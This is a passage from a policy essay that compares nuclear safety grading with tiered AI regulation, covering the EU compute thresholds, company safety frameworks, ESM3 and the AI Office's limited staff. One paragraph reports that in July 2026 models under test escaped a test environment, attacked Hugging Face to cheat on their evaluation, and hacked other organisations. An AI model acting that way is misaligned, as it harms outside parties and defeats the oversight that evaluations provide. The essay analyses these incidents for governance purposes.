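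Earlier versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to stop training or releasing a model until it could provide the safeguards the model needed. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

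The change weakens the thresholds, though the argument about competitors may well be right. Previously, Anthropic could not proceed with a model that crossed a threshold until the model's safeguards were ready. Now it can proceed if it judges that stopping while competitors continue would do little good. California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers can still change a framework if they publish the new version and explain any important change.

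OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for several dangers and sets out how the company should respond as a model approaches one of these levels.

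### Nuclear grading beside AI tiers

The EU's threshold determines whether a provider has certain duties, whereas IAEA grading mainly changes how an operator meets each duty. A provider that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has all four extra duties under Article 55. If it used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, it would have no duty under that article to test the model for dangerous behaviour, unless it or the Commission found that the model had high-impact capabilities. Under IAEA grading, the safety analysis reports for a small and a large research reactor cover the same topics in different depth.

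The contrast is only partial, because the 10²³ figure works somewhat like a nuclear exemption level and the Code of Practice adds some grading within the upper tier.

| | Nuclear grading | Compute tiers (EU) | Capability tiers (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is sorted | Research reactors | General-purpose AI models | The company's own models |
| Measure | How far radiation could reach, plus expert judgement | Mainly training compute | Tests for dangerous abilities |
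| Classes | Three hazard categories | Two tiers | Several levels, with separate thresholds for different dangers |
| What varies | Mainly how strictly each requirement applies | Mainly which duties apply | Safeguards against theft and misuse |
| Who decides | The operator and the national regulator | Lawmakers set the threshold; the Commission can change it or designate models | The company |

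## Whether AI tiers can do what nuclear grading does

The case for sorting AI models into tiers, as nuclear regulators sort reactors, rests on four premises:

1. Regulators can rank models by hazard before anyone comes to harm.
2. Something easy to measure, such as training compute, tracks that hazard.
3. Stricter duties make the more hazardous models safer.
4. The regulator has enough expertise to decide what no formula can.

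If all of these premises are true, tiers concentrate effort where it prevents the most harm. Nuclear regulators can defend the premises fairly well for reactors. Each premise is weaker for AI models, and the one with the least evidence is that stricter duties improve safety.

### Ranking hazard in advance

A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains. Engineers can calculate that amount from the fuel, the power and the planned operation, so they know an upper limit on the hazard before the reactor starts.

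Nobody can calculate such a limit for an AI model. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and a test may miss an ability because the testers did not know how to bring it out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often discover an ability only after training, or even after release. Tests therefore give a lower limit on the hazard, but a cautious regulator would want an upper limit.

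The hazard can also grow after training. A model often does better if its operator lets it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keeps the best answer. It can do still more with memory and tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the computation spent on a model in use can sometimes rival a small training run. Yet the EU AI Act and President Biden's revoked order set thresholds only for training.

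One reply is to test every model before release and regrade it when something important changes, much as nuclear regulators review proposed modifications to a reactor. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on general-purpose models in October 2025, and one of them sets out a framework for treating a modified model as new based on changes in its behaviour. Behaviour seems a better trigger than the amount of extra training, because a little retraining can remove a model's built-in safeguards. But somebody has to notice the change. A reactor has one operator, who must tell the regulator about modifications, whereas thousands of companies may connect the same AI model to new tools. If the developer has published the model, anyone can alter it in private.

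Testing before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). A New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) called the OpenAI case a murky area for enforcement, since the Act generally exempts testing done before release.

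Belfield proposes assessing the risk before training begins. A developer would submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, covering the abilities it expects the model to have, its security and its plans for testing. Nuclear plant operators already submit safety cases of this kind. Later, regulators might have to approve the largest runs in advance. The timing of the assessment would be right, but the developer would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, largely from its planned compute and the behaviour of earlier models.

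### Compute as a proxy

General language models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, but training compute is much less closely linked to harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to risk because harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

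ESM3, a biological model that designs proteins, is a good test of the proxy. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or some keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Training took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for general-purpose models and about a tenth of the figure for the systemic-risk tier. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's provider should have the upper-tier duties and concludes that the Act hardly regulates ESM3 at present.

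Compute is only part of the reason ESM3 falls outside the upper tier. Only a general-purpose model can enter that tier, and the Commission's usual test for one also requires the model to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 produces proteins, so it does not meet the test. On this reading, it would stay outside the tier even if its developer had used a hundred times as much compute.

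It is uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that the model could make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did no experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. The case is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of a dangerous model, though the gap would matter just as much for a more capable successor.

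Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that compute was only meant as an easy first filter. Koessler and colleagues would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then base the important decisions on capability tests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But to designate ESM3, it would first have to interpret "general-purpose" broadly enough to include a model that performs many tasks within biology. Qureshi and colleagues think the existing text allows this, but they would like the Commission to revise the guidelines too, which needs no new legislation. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which would be more reliable but slower.

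A better-designed proxy would have helped, since ESM3 is well above the lower threshold that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Joint Research Centre's studies also cover more than compute, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of reach (how widely people use a model) as a criterion for systemic risk.

### The ageing of the 10²⁵ threshold

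The EU's figure dates from 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that only a few models exceeded in 2023 soon covers many.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in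 the following months. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the threshold at 10²⁵.

Ansari describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The review matters more than the new number, because if the compute used to train the largest models keeps doubling every six months, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset less than two years of growth.

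It is less clear that the threshold should rise at all as the largest models grow. Nuclear regulators do not move a radioactive source into a less dangerous category because hospitals have started buying stronger ones. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Belfield's figure for GPT-4, did not become less hazardous when larger models appeared. If anything, better algorithms now let developers get more ability from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

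There are two good arguments for raising the threshold for the upper tier. Years of experience with models of GPT-4's size may have shown that they are less dangerous than legislators feared, and the AI Office has few staff and may need a shorter list. The Commission should say which argument it is relying on. If it raises the threshold to reduce the regulator's workload, rather than because the models are less dangerous, those that drop out of the upper tier may still need some of that tier's duties.

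### Whether stricter duties make models safer

A regulator who puts a reactor in a higher category knows roughly what the extra requirements will achieve. Engineers have tested pumps, valves and containment structures for decades and can estimate how often they fail. They can compare the result with a stated limit. In Britain, according to Koessler and colleagues, the risk that a nuclear plant will kill a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

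*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major AI framework, including the EU AI Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. A provider could therefore carry out every upper-tier duty without anyone knowing whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million.

Safeguards for AI models are also less predictable than pumps. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A model that passes a safety test may therefore fail a slightly different one.

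Some duties have a firmer basis. Protecting a model from theft is largely a matter of computer security, where experts can at least specify which attackers a defence should stop. Belfield describes a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks defences in this way, and wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs. The duties to evaluate models and report incidents give the regulator information it needs to write better rules. They may be worth imposing even though nobody can yet say how much they reduce the risk.

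Levy and Perl would go further and have a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applied. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, where a failure is easy to recognise. The method would not help much with a model that someone might use to make a weapon, because the tests measure a system's own random errors and leave out deliberate attacks.

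### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to bring risk limits into AI regulation without relying on them too heavily. They would use the limits to help set capability thresholds, in three steps:

1. Decide what likelihood and severity of harm is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

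Suppose, for example, that a regulator lets a model add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack (the figures here are invented). If analysts expect five serious attempts a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by about 1 in 50,000. Biologists would estimate how much technical help would have that effect, and evaluators would test whether the model can provide it. But if there were really 50 attempts a year, the limit for each would be ten times stricter, at 1 in 500,000. Analysts have little data on the number of attempts, so the regulator could easily set the capability threshold too high or too low.

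Even so, the method has advantages. Companies now set separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and other dangers, and may accept far more risk from one than from another without realising it. A common limit would expose the difference. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the results and then decide that the risk is acceptable. And it would force companies to consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how probable that was.

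Nuclear regulators already work in a similar way. US regulators use risk limits to help decide which safety measures to require. Inspectors can use the D values for radioactive sources instead of modelling injuries themselves.

The main difficulty is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company that cannot change its risk limit may be tempted to produce a lower estimate. Setting the limit also means weighing possible deaths against the benefits of a technology with many uses, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately set it. For now, they recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible, but it leaves companies free to set aside an inconvenient estimate. If companies had to publish the estimate and their reasons for departing from it, outsiders could at least check them.

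### Whether the regulator can judge

Nuclear grading depends on expert judgement throughout, and the EU's AI Office has few people to exercise it. Stan reported in July 2026 that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A New York Times article, as summarised by Uuk, put the AI safety unit at about 40 in late September. If 30 models were above the threshold, a unit of 40 would have about 1.3 people per model.

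A regulator can leave some of the testing to the companies it oversees. Nuclear operators write their own safety analyses, and the regulator checks them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar division of labour for advanced AI. Governments would begin with broad principles, have regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and add more specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That assumption is plausible, but the arrangement works only if regulators can recognise a poor analysis, and developers have an interest in making theirs look good. Schuett and colleagues accordingly call for governments to build up regulators' capacity urgently.

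The AI Office has started by collecting information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the AI Office had presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum. These are reasonable first steps for a new regulator, but the office will face a harder test when it has to reject a company's assessment of its own model.

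### The model, the developer or the use

AI regulators have to choose whether to grade a system, its owner or its purpose. Nuclear regulators rarely face this choice, because a reactor usually has one operator, one site and a limited range of uses.

A nuclear power station might use one language model both to summarise maintenance records and to advise control-room staff in an emergency. The model's compute and abilities are the same in both jobs, but an error in a summary might waste an engineer's afternoon, while bad advice in an emergency could contribute to an accident. In this case it makes sense to grade by use, based on what would happen if the AI failed and whether a person or another system would catch the error in time. The EU AI Act already grades AI systems by use.

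Grading by use is much less effective against deliberate misuse, because a terrorist won't tell regulators how they plan to use a model. Koessler and colleagues note that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help someone develop toxins. For such risks, regulators have to assess what a model can do, regardless of what its provider intended.

The July 2026 incidents are a reason to grade developers as well. They happened inside the companies before release, when the models had no customers or approved use. A developer's grade could determine how securely it must isolate its tests and protect unfinished models. The grade should depend on the company's most dangerous work rather than its revenue.

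### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many critics reject nuclear models for AI altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and collects the main objections. Ian Stewart, for example, stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private organisations do much of the research. Most of the objections target proposals for an "IAEA for AI", and several concern the agency's safeguards inspections, so they have less force against safety grading.

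| Objection | Against AI safeguards | Against AI safety grading |
|---|---|---|
| Software is hard to detect | Strong, because inspectors look for undeclared work | Limited, because regulators grade models they know about |
| The IAEA struggles to enforce its rules | Strong | Weak, because national regulators enforce safety |
| Private companies lead development | Moderate, because states make the agreements | Weak, because safety regulators oversee private operators too |
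| Countries disagree about the risks | Strong | Moderate, because each country can set its own limits |
| AI changes quickly | Strong | Strong, because grades go out of date |
| AI has many uses | Moderate | Strong, because there is no single hazard to measure |

Safety grading still needs some verification, though much less than a treaty between rivals would. Ansari observes that the EU and the United States have relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical means of checking the figures. A developer that under-reported its compute could stay in the lower tier.

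Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ a great deal. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing the problem, warnings about what will not work, and examples of ambitious policies that governments once took seriously. The warnings are the most useful to someone designing AI tiers. For instance, power is a better guide to a reactor's hazard than compute is to a model's, and understanding why helps to show what a compute threshold should not decide alone.

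Hatz also finds that the works on domestic safety regulation, the group closest to the graded approach, are "quite optimistic" about adapting nuclear methods. That optimism deserves some caution because the review included only works that used the nuclear field to make recommendations for AI, and people who thought the comparison worthless had little reason to write one. One of the works recommends requiring developers to show, as nuclear operators do, that their activities keep certain risks below specified limits. Someone would have to set those limits before a regulator could enforce the rule.
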